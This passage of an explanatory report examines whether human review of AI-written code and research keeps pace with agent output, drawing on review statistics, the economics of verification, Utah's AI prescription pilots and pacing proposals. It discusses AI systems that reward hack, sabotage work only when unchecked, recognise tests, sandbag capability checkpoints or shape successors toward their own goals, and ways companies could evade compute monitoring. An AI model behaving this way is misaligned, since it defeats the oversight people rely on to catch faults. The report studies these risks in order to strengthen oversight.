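| Meta's 2026 example, riskiest 10% | 100 | 40% | 13 |
| Meta's 2024 model, riskiest half | 500 | 15% | 8 |
| No sorting, people read everything | 1,000 | none | 5 |

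With the 2024 model, 50 hours of careful reading stops only three more dangerous changes than reading 50 changes picked at random. The 2026 example does much better with twice the hours, but it still lets through more than twice as many dangerous changes as reading everything would.

The true results could be worse, because the machine check may miss the same changes that the sorting software mislabels as harmless, especially if the same AI model does both. If the check missed 90% of the mislabelled changes instead of half, 38 dangerous changes would get through with the 2024 model. But the two can also fail independently, which helps. Anthropic describes a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service. It looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but Code Review flagged it as critical.

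A team can test its sorting by having people read a random sample of the low-risk pile. If a fraction *f* of the pile is dangerous, a sample of *n* changes will include at least one dangerous change with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With the 2024 model, about 41 of the 950 low-risk changes would be dangerous, and a sample of 45 would include at least one of them about 86% of the time. Sampling can therefore expose a bad sorting system, but it is likely to miss a rare catastrophic change. If only one change in the pile could cause a disaster, the same sample would include it less than 5% of the time.

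### Whether capacity can keep up

Sorting work by risk reduces the share that people read, but their reading hours still grow with the total volume. If the team's output rises eightfold, reading the riskiest 5% takes 400 hours a week instead of 50. The team then has to find more reviewers or let machines review more of the work.

Good reviewers take years to train. Code output per Anthropic engineer tripled in the year to March 2026. If output kept tripling every year and a reviewer needed three years of experience, people who started training now would face 27 times today's volume when they finished. Growth may well slow before then, but employers would have to predict the volume years ahead to hire enough reviewers.

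AI may also make the training less effective. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Using AI impaired the skills a reviewer needs, which are understanding the concepts and being able to read and debug code, and it didn't save significant time on average. Outside auditors are scarcer still, and Bodkin and colleagues expect them to need the same introduction to a company's systems as its new technical staff.

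Better AI tools help with review, but they also raise output. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, so the two abilities are likely to improve together. Supporters of the hopeful view can reply that finding a fault usually takes less work than writing correct code. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computing spent on writing the code, although its performance fell faster on AI-written code when they reduced the computing it could use. If checking code continues to take less computing than writing it, a company can keep machine review in step with output by buying more computing.

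People still have to decide what to do about the findings. If 54% of 1,000 weekly changes receive comments, and an engineer needs ten minutes to deal with each of those changes, the decisions take 90 hours a week. At eight times the volume, they take 720 hours. For people to keep up, the tools would have to reduce the number of decisions, or the time each one properly needs, as fast as output grows.

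## The view that approval will continue while real checking fades

If better tools can't cut the number of decisions as fast as output grows, reviewers have to save time somewhere. One prediction is that they will keep approving work but examine it less and less. This could happen without anyone deciding on it, with each reviewer skimming a little more each month. The company's records would still show that a person had approved everything.

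### Reports from inside the companies

Some researchers think real checking is already fading while approval continues. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who wrote of barely looking at raw code, argues more broadly that people are losing both "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. People can lose the ability to judge code when they stop working closely with it, and the will when careful judgement no longer seems worth the effort.

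Selsam offers no measurements, and most of the statement is about a different problem, models' increasing ability to recognise when people are testing them. Selsam also cautions that AI has sped up coding much more than the rest of research. Researchers still have to design and interpret ambiguous experiments, decide what to scale up and when, and wait for large experiments to finish. They could keep making those decisions after losing touch with the code, but they would be relying on results from programs they no longer know.

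Bodkin and colleagues collected similar remarks. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the model Astra to read another's output, and that "1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reports a software conference talk in which OpenAI's Brian Yang explained how a team built ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code and reviewed the proposed changes in batches. These are anecdotes from people who chose to speak, so they can't show how common the experience is.

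### Why a company would use unchecked work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic explanation. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They picture the economy as a long list of tasks, each with two costs. The first is the cost of having AI do the task:

*cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × accumulated knowledge)*

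This cost keeps falling as companies buy more computing and gather more data. The second is the cost of having a person make sure that the work is good:

*cost to verify = reviewer's wage × feedback delay / reviewer's experience*

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work is sound. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost because whoever vouches for the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experienced reviewers can often foresee the outcome, which shortens the effective delay. But they are paid more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive even as it gets quicker.

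Feedback delays in AI research vary just as widely. Researchers can see immediately when code crashes, but a flaw in the training data may not show until a company has trained a model on it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that fixing the flaw then means training the model again.

In the model, a company gives a task to AI when that costs less than a person's wage. It has a person verify the result only when that costs less than its checking budget, the most it is willing to pay for assurance. The difference between the two shares of tasks is what Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap:

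*gap = share of tasks worth automating − share of tasks people can afford to verify*

Suppose, for illustration, that AI is cheaper than people for half of all tasks, and that people can afford to verify half. Suppose also that feedback delays are evenly spread and unrelated to how hard a task is to automate. The table shows what happens when computing power doubles, and then when reviewers lose half their experience.

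| | Worth automating | Affordable to verify | Gap | Automated but too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 25% |
| Computing power doubles | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 50% |
| Reviewers also lose half their experience | 100% | 25% | 75 points | 75% |

The last column matters most for safety. Even when the gap is zero, AI does a quarter of all tasks with no affordable way for people to check them, because the tasks people can check aren't always the ones AI does. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gap as a rough gauge of pressure.

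Reviewers lose experience in the model because they gain it by doing routine work, and AI takes that work over. In the simplest version,

*long-run experience = (time on routine work + time on deliberate practice) / rate of forgetting*

If people do half as much routine work and don't practise in some other way, their experience eventually halves. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". They add that senior experts speed up their own replacement, because each correction they make can become training data for the next model.

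Catalini and colleagues argue that a company often won't hold back work until someone has verified it, because the company gains the full saving from automation but bears only part of the damage if something goes wrong. Say a check costs $2,000, and there is a 1% chance that the work contains a fault that would do $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10,000, so the check is worth making. But if the company would have to pay for only $100,000 of that damage, its own expected loss is $1,000, and it saves money by skipping the check.

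Competition adds to the temptation, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI*, an article about the model, Catalini compares the hidden risk to technical debt, the later work that shortcuts in software create, and predicts that "at some point, it'll come due".

### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues derive these results mathematically and do not fit the core model to data. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing as given, and assume that people do less routine work as AI becomes able to do more of it. The closest they come to a test is citing Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the idea of a missing junior loop, but it doesn't show that future reviewers will know less.

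The checking budget is the assumption most open to change. If a court or an insurer made the company in the example pay for the whole $1 million of damage, the $2,000 check would become worth paying for. Catalini and colleagues make this point, and also expect better monitoring tools and simulated practice to help. Their model therefore describes a tendency that companies and governments could resist.

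It also leaves out the approval itself. In the equations, people either have the resources to verify a task or they don't, and no reviewer signs without reading. A company might openly merge code that nobody has reviewed, so the prediction that approvals will continue depends on a further assumption that a careless approval takes almost no effort and looks the same in the records as a careful one.

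### How automation wears down skill and attention

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article about industrial control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with having people supervise machines. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch the machine and step in when it fails, but stepping in takes skill, and people keep a skill only by using it. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, and that later generations would not have that advantage. Most senior engineers at AI companies likewise learned to program before AI agents existed, so the quality of review today may be a poor guide to its quality in ten years.

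Research may depend on routine work in the same way. Feng and Liu (2026) argue in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* that researchers have long developed their intuition partly by cleaning data and chasing bugs. They did not measure this, but their argument gets some support from Shen and Tamkin's experiments, in which developers learned less about a new programming library when they used AI. A 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of them and felt less ownership of them.

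Both studies looked at people learning or writing something new, so they are more relevant to whether companies can train the next generation of reviewers. Neither shows that an engineer with twenty years' experience forgets how to read code after a year of directing agents.

Reviewers can also stop checking while they still have the skill to do it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports without checking it. It leads people to miss faults when the system raises no alarm, or to act on false alarms. More explanation doesn't always help. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), when developers supply huge amounts of it, people may give up trying to understand a system and follow its advice blindly.

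Attention also fades when there is rarely anything to find. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional irregular jumps of its hand, and within about half an hour they began to miss more of the jumps. Code review is less monotonous, but better agents make faults rarer. An engineer who reviews ten changes a day and finds a serious fault in one of every twenty is reminded every other day that reading matters. If agents improve until only one change in 500 has such a fault, the engineer is reminded about once every ten weeks.

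Some of this inattention is rational. If a careful reading takes 30 minutes and would prevent a bug that takes 20 hours to fix, it saves time only when more than 2.5% of changes contain such a bug. Below that rate, skimming makes sense for ordinary bugs. But a careful reading may also be the only chance to notice sabotage or a broken safety test, which could do far more harm than the loss of 20 hours, mostly to people other than the engineer.

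A similar calculation appears in a 2020 economic model by Susan Athey and colleagues, which Catalini and colleagues discuss. When an AI makes most of the decisions in the model, workers put less effort into gathering information and "fall asleep at the wheel". An organisation can therefore do better by leaving decisions with people, even when the AI predicts more accurately. The organisation may even choose not to make the AI more reliable.

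Accountability can counter this decline in checking. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had students and professional pilots carry out simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors. People who feel accountable may already be more careful, which could explain some of the difference, but the finding suggests that companies can influence how carefully people check. Much depends on what they hold reviewers accountable for. Engineers have a reason to approve changes quickly if their manager counts merges, and a reason to read a change if they may later have to explain it to an outsider. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose rely partly on this second kind of accountability.

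### Reviews in open-source AI projects

The figures on open-source AI projects mentioned earlier are the best available data on whether reviewers are paying less attention. They come from Bodkin and colleagues, who examined 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Contributors merged between 54,000 and 162,000 changes a quarter. To treat all periods alike, they counted only reviews and comments made within eight weeks of a change being submitted.

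The researchers identified AI use from traces such as an automatic "Generated with Claude Code" note or an account belonging to a known agent. These traces appeared in no submitted changes in early 2024 and in 17% of them by the second quarter of 2026. The true share is certainly higher, because many tools leave no trace.

The table gives the main results, along with the average length of a change and the number of comments per change, both calculated from the study's published totals. It excludes accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes.

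| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines in an average reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments on an average reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Project rules help explain how the review rate can hold steady while comments per thousand lines fall. Many projects configure their software so that nobody can merge a change until someone else has approved it. A reviewer can approve with one click, without reading the change. Refusing takes more work, because the reviewer has to explain the objection and then read a new version. A reviewer who is short of time therefore has a reason to approve. US patent examiners similarly grant more applications when they have less time for each.

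Reviews do disappear where no such rule applies. The study separately tracked 42 accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. Part of that drop reflects new repositories entering the data, since the rate was still 44% in projects that were active throughout. Over the same period, these accounts' share of all merged changes grew from about 5% to 15%. With them included, the share of all changes that a person reviewed fell from 76% to 68%. The steady rate of nearly 80% therefore describes ordinary contributors, while across all accounts some reviews have become less thorough and others no longer happen.

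### Other explanations for the missing comments

Much of the decline in comments per thousand lines is due to longer changes. The average reviewed change with no detected AI use had 65% more lines and 24% fewer comments in June 2026 than in early 2024. If changes had stayed the same length, comments per thousand lines would have fallen by only about a quarter.

Whether that is reassuring depends on what the extra lines do. Agents often write more code than a task needs, and a reviewer can reasonably skip repetitive tests or files that a program generated. The study counted such files, up to 20,000 lines per change. But if the extra lines are substantive, each one needs as much attention as before and is getting less. People wrote about twice as many comments a month on ordinary contributors' changes as in early 2024, but on nearly five times as many lines. Both totals rose partly because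 the study covered more projects by 2026, but they suggest that reviewers are falling behind even though they are working as hard as before.

Automated reviewers may also be making comments that people used to make, and the study counted only human comments. If an automated reviewer has already pointed out the obvious bugs, people have less to add. In *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, 龙 reports on an interview with Tibo Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. According to the article, OpenAI requires an AI security scan of every change and automatically blocks any change the scan flags. Sottiaux expects machines to take over checks for correctness and security. In his view, people should then discuss what a change is meant to achieve, ideally before anyone writes it. Such discussion would leave no comments on the finished code, even if it prevented more mistakes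 than the comments used to.

Changes in the set of projects over time are a weaker explanation for the decline, because comments per thousand lines also fell in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, to 52% of the early-2024 level for changes with no detected AI use and to 36% for the rest. The decline in comments on changes with no detected AI use is not strong evidence against an effect of AI, because agents probably wrote some of those changes.

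Comments have some value as a sign of quality. A 2014 study of three large software projects, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, found that how actively people took part in reviews helped predict how many defects turned up after release, but it predates AI-written code and automated reviewers. The new data don't include defect counts, so they can't show whether more faults are getting through. They do show that a steady review rate doesn't prove people are checking as carefully as they once did.

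### How much understanding an approval needs

Reviewers have never understood everything about a large program, so the practical question is how little they can understand before their approval stops meaning anything. In a 2026 position paper, Lin, Ge and colleagues propose a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, people may still have the authority to oversee a system, but they can't do so meaningfully. The paper suggests periodically testing people without AI assistance to see whether they remain above the threshold.

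Bodkin and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that has fallen below such a minimum. Five researchers build a program that runs many experiments, scores the resulting models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, someone reviewed every change, and all the tests pass. An auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early. The team lead says the program leaves it out of the ranking, but it actually replaces the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so a failed run can beat successful ones. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened.

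The lead can describe the program's design well, and the gap appears only when the auditor asks a follow-up question. Review rates, comment counts and test results would not have revealed it. Lin and colleagues have not measured where their threshold lies, and it presumably differs between a script that draws charts and one that selects which model other teams will use. Finding out where a company stands relative to that threshold would mean asking its engineers to explain, without help from AI, the code they have approved. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no frontier company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what their agents produce.

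## The view that human reviewers should leave the routine work

If a person's approval involves little real checking, a company could stop requiring it for routine work. People would still choose the goals, write the rules and step in when something went wrong. The company would at least know which work nobody had read, which it can't tell when reviewers approve work carelessly.

### The case for taking people out

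Expert reviewers are inconsistent even when they have time to read. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, according to figures that Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use as a benchmark for human reviewers in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*.

Review is also slow. According to Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with agents, it still runs at human speed, as do planning and deployment. (Anthropic nonetheless advises companies to keep people in the loop.)

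The argument that a reviewer who can't follow the work adds delay without safety can be written as a sum:

*value of a review = chance of a fault × chance the reviewer catches it × harm avoided − cost of the reviewer's time − cost of the delay*

Suppose one code change in 1,000 contains a fault that would cost $100,000 to fix. A reviewer who catches half of these faults saves $50 per change on average. A reviewer who barely understands the code and catches 2% saves $2, which is less than even a five-minute review costs. But if the fault would do $100 million of damage, catching 2% is worth $2,000 per change. The argument for removing human reviewers is therefore much stronger for routine code than for work that could lead to a disaster.

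Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users for permission before actions such as deleting a file outside the expected folder. mvidmar (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the requests and that Anthropic dropped the step by default in August 2026. The approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't checking, since most of the actions may have been harmless. Users refused about 7% of the requests, so the change is safe only if something else now stops the actions they were right to refuse.

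Delay harms other people too. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues that letting AI handle routine prescription renewals could lighten clinicians' workload and give more patients access to care. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who ran the trial in which Claude agents beat two human researchers at a safety problem, argue similarly that every hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem takes an hour away from vaguer and riskier ideas that need human judgement more.

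### Who wants removal and who only expects it

Some of the best-known statements about fully automated research are forecasts, not arguments for removing human reviewers. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) predicts in *Automating AI Research* that AI will automate the whole process, but calls this a "reluctant view" and doubts that society is ready. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecasts that each frontier company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI.

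Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, comes closer to recommending that human reviewers leave the routine work. In July 2026 Cherny posted "Steps of AI Adoption", which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. At step 3, agents run the development process and people manage by exception, meaning that they intervene only when something looks wrong. Automated reviews and limits on the agents' inputs serve as guardrails. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, hundreds to thousands of them run at once, and a person will "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny wrote that Anthropic was "on step 3 and pushing toward 4", so the steps partly describe what the company already does and partly what it plans to do.

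Cherny seems to work this way already. Fortune (2026) reports that Cherny was managing a few hundred agents on the morning of a talk, and on some days manages thousands or tens of thousands. An eight-hour day divided equally among 1,000 agents leaves about 29 seconds for each. Management by exception avoids that problem, but it relies on an automated system to recognise the exceptions.

According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, the Claude Code team lets Claude handle style, early bug-catching and tests, but still wants a person to review legal questions and security-sensitive code. The security company StrongDM has gone further and tried delegating software development to AI completely. According to gentic.news' *Simon Willison's 'Stages of AI Adoption'*, the programmer Simon Willison called that approach "wildly irresponsible" for serious software, but worth understanding.

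### Research systems that check their own work

Bodkin and colleagues name two projects that embrace AI research without human oversight. They describe one of these, by Lu and colleagues, as an agenda for automating AI research without human inspection. Lu and colleagues are more cautious in their own paper, which presents The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, writes code, runs experiments, writes a paper on the results and then reviews it.

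With the organisers' permission, the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it as planned. Nobody edited the papers, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage, based partly on whether the code correctly carried out the idea. The researchers say that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers among many others, at greater cost, but someone would still have had to find the good ones.

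The experiment used models from 2025, which newer ones have long overtaken, but its results for automated review still show how a single accuracy figure can hide a difference that matters for safety. The AI reviewer combined five AI-written reviews into one decision, and Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of a conference.

| | NeurIPS reviewers, 2021 | AI reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
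| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| Rejected papers it would have accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers it would have rejected | 52% | 17% |

People and the AI tied on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, although they judged papers from different conferences. People turned away good papers more often, while the AI let bad ones through three times as often as people did. Letting bad work through is the worse error for a safety gate, though it may not be for a conference.

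Lu and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could run dangerous experiments, and they say more research is needed to make open-ended exploratory AI safe and keep it aligned with human values.

Bodkin and colleagues' other example is the start-up Recursive, which advocates automation more openly. In its mission statement, Recursive argues that AI that repeatedly improves itself is the fastest path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that the benefits of creating it safely "cannot be overstated". Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, validates the result and chooses what to try next. The system set records on three benchmarks, including one for how fast it could train a small model.

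A computer can check such results fairly easily, because the goal is a number. The main danger is reward hacking, where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Recursive has described automated review techniques for detecting this, and acknowledges that achieving safety is an open research problem. The company promises to prioritise safety, but that promise includes no explanation of how a fully automated process would stay safe while the problem remains open.

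### Utah's gradual withdrawal of physicians

A medical pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages. It began in October 2026 and lets an AI system from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check only a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A breast screening trial has also tested AI in place of a second reader, and US regulators have withdrawn some inspectors from slaughter lines.

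Utah set similar schedules for Doctronic and Legion, two companies whose AI systems renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published Legion's terms, and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, describes Doctronic's.

| Company | Approval beforehand | Review afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |
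| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each drug class | Soon after each prescription | About 10%, at random |

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending Doctronic's pilot immediately, warning that patients who renew prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the next phase would begin only after the system had proved consistently safe. That answered the board's worry about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase.

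Utah also tries to keep the companies careful after physicians step back. Under its 12-month agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state doesn't endorse the technology. Nolla is responsible for monitoring it and can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm.

### What 500 clean cases can show

Suppose physicians find no failures among Nolla's first 500 patients. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^500. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. At any higher rate, physicians would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

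*highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence ≈ 3 / number of cases without a failure*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures that rate would cause in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A clean record of any length can't rule out about three failures in the next run of the same length. After 500 changes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, though it may be much lower, or even zero. An AI company can build up such a record quickly, because a team that makes 2,400 code changes a week reaches 500 in about a day. But at that volume, a 0.6% failure rate would mean about 14 faulty changes every week.

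The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. If they notice only half, 500 apparently clean cases are consistent with a failure rate of 1.2%. The count should restart whenever a change to the system could affect its decisions. Restarting may be manageable for an acne service, but AI companies replace their models every few months.

Utah's pass marks would let Legion pass the first stage with four disagreements between its AI and physicians in 250 requests, a result consistent with a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%. Nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests would be consistent with a rate as high as 1.6%. Some disagreements may not be errors by the AI, since physicians also disagree with one another. The AI and a physician can also agree on a wrong decision. Deseret News (2026) reports Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment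 plans 99% of the time, but if both renew a drug that the patient should have stopped taking, the case counts as a success.

As with sampling low-risk code changes, random checks in the final stage mainly catch faults that recur. If physicians check 10% of prescriptions, they have a 90% chance of catching an error at least once if it has occurred 22 times, but only a 10% chance if it has occurred once. The same arithmetic applies to the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5% of it, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance.

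### Rare and deliberate faults

A good record on ordinary cases is weak evidence about rare ones. If a fault appears only in circumstances that arise once in 100,000 cases, there is about a 0.5% chance that the first 500 cases will include those circumstances. The problem is worse if a system causes faults deliberately, because it may behave well only while people are checking. A published schedule makes it easy to predict when the checks will stop. Deliberate faults are a remote worry for a system that chooses acne creams, but a serious one for AI systems that help build their own successors, especially as models get better at recognising tests.

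Random checks make such behaviour harder to hide, but they work only if the reviewer recognises the sabotage and the company can undo the damage. Replacing a prescription for the wrong cream is usually easy, but removing a flaw from a trained model is much harder.

Supporters of removal can reply that human review has the same weakness. Engineers also build their reputations on ordinary cases, few of them have ever had to catch deliberate sabotage, and their attention fades when they rarely find anything. This is a good reason not to assume that a human signature provides protection, but a weaker reason to remove people, because they may catch faults the AI misses. Copies of one model can share a blind spot and repeat the same mistake in every case they review. The useful comparison is between AI review alone and AI review with a person, and even an unreliable person may be worth keeping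 when the possible harm is large enough.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until a company has made a strong safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. For routine code that a company can easily reverse, a long record and random checks might be enough. For a large training run, a record of ordinary approvals would be much weaker evidence.

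Planting faults for reviewers to find can provide some of the missing evidence about both people and AI. By the rule of three, a reviewer would have to catch about 300 planted faults without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the escape rate (the fraction of faulty items that pass undetected) is below 1%. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of fault the testers had thought to plant.

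## The view that research should be held to the pace of review

A company whose agents produce more work than people can check could have the agents produce less. The amount of reading depends on how much work the agents produce, what share of it is reviewed and how long reviewers spend on each item. Volume is the easiest of these to limit openly, because anyone can see a queue of work waiting for review, while skimming doesn't show up in the company's records.

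Holding research to the pace of review would also clearly slow it down. In the earlier example, ten engineers could carefully review 300 code changes a week while their agents could write 2,400, so holding the agents to 300 would give up seven-eighths of the output. The research would slow down by less than that, because the team could drop its least useful changes first and have the agents spend longer testing the rest. But the company would still have to accept slower research every week to prevent faults that might never have been noticed.

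In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. Pacing AI means controlling how soon systems of a given capability arrive.

### Human approval of self-improvement

Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a stricter statement in Beijing in 2024. They said no AI should be able to replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes scientists as having called for a red line of this kind.

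Frontier companies may still comply with the statement's literal wording. People approve AI-led work at Anthropic, and none of the company's research was fully autonomous in August. But an engineer can give explicit approval to code without reading it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and that a company can honour the statement only if its staff understand the work.

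It is also unclear what counts as self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that AI companies have used models for years to do mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. He reserves the term "full" recursive self-improvement for models that build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

A precise rule for automated AI research may miss the danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated AI research. One said that the more concrete the line, the "more decoupled" it becomes from the risk of an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability.

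### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

In mid-November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice. Some of the most detailed answers have come from Amodei and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Amodei proposed three steps in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, which lets outsiders see what a company is doing but doesn't stop any work.

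*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation. Under its "speed limit", a company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei still rejects stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic also took a smaller step of its own when it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports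 that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

Neither measure depends on how much work people have reviewed. During a six-week delay in pretraining, agents that write 2,400 changes a week would add another 14,400. Even if the agents stopped, ten engineers who together review 300 changes a week would get through only 1,800, less than the agents normally write in a week. Six weeks may be long enough to improve the security of a model's weights, but reviewers would still be far behind.

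### Limits on computing and on new models

The AI Futures Project would limit the computing that goes into research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies spend at least 70% of their computing on running models for customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used that share for capabilities research would pay the full cost of the work and share the benefits with its competitors.

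They also propose a mandatory lag, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The lag would delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals. It would also give people nine months to learn a model's typical faults before they had to review its research.

| Measure | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | How a company could evade it |
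|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Alignment and security below the company's new standard | Pretraining of one model | Anthropic | Lower the standard |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model advances the frontier | Its use in capabilities research | Anthropic | Label the research as safety work |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | A new model is much more capable | Its use in capabilities research | Government | Improve models in steps too small to count |
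| Computing minimums | None, since they always apply | Capabilities research above the remaining share | Government, with outside auditors | Use unmonitored chips |
| Nine-month lag | A model is less than nine months old | Its use in AI research | Government, with outside auditors | Disguise research as ordinary use |

Amodei's September plan is harder to fit into the table. Bodkin and colleagues say it uses capability checkpoints, with governments and industry deciding together how fast to proceed. A company could evade the checkpoints by training its models to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably catch this by training the models further on research tasks and by searching the company's work for signs that it had trained them to do badly.

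Nearly all these schemes are vulnerable to unmonitored computing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a waiting period requires auditors to verify how a company uses its chips, because the company could otherwise run the forbidden research on unmonitored machines. On the website for a related proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that a basic accounting system would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

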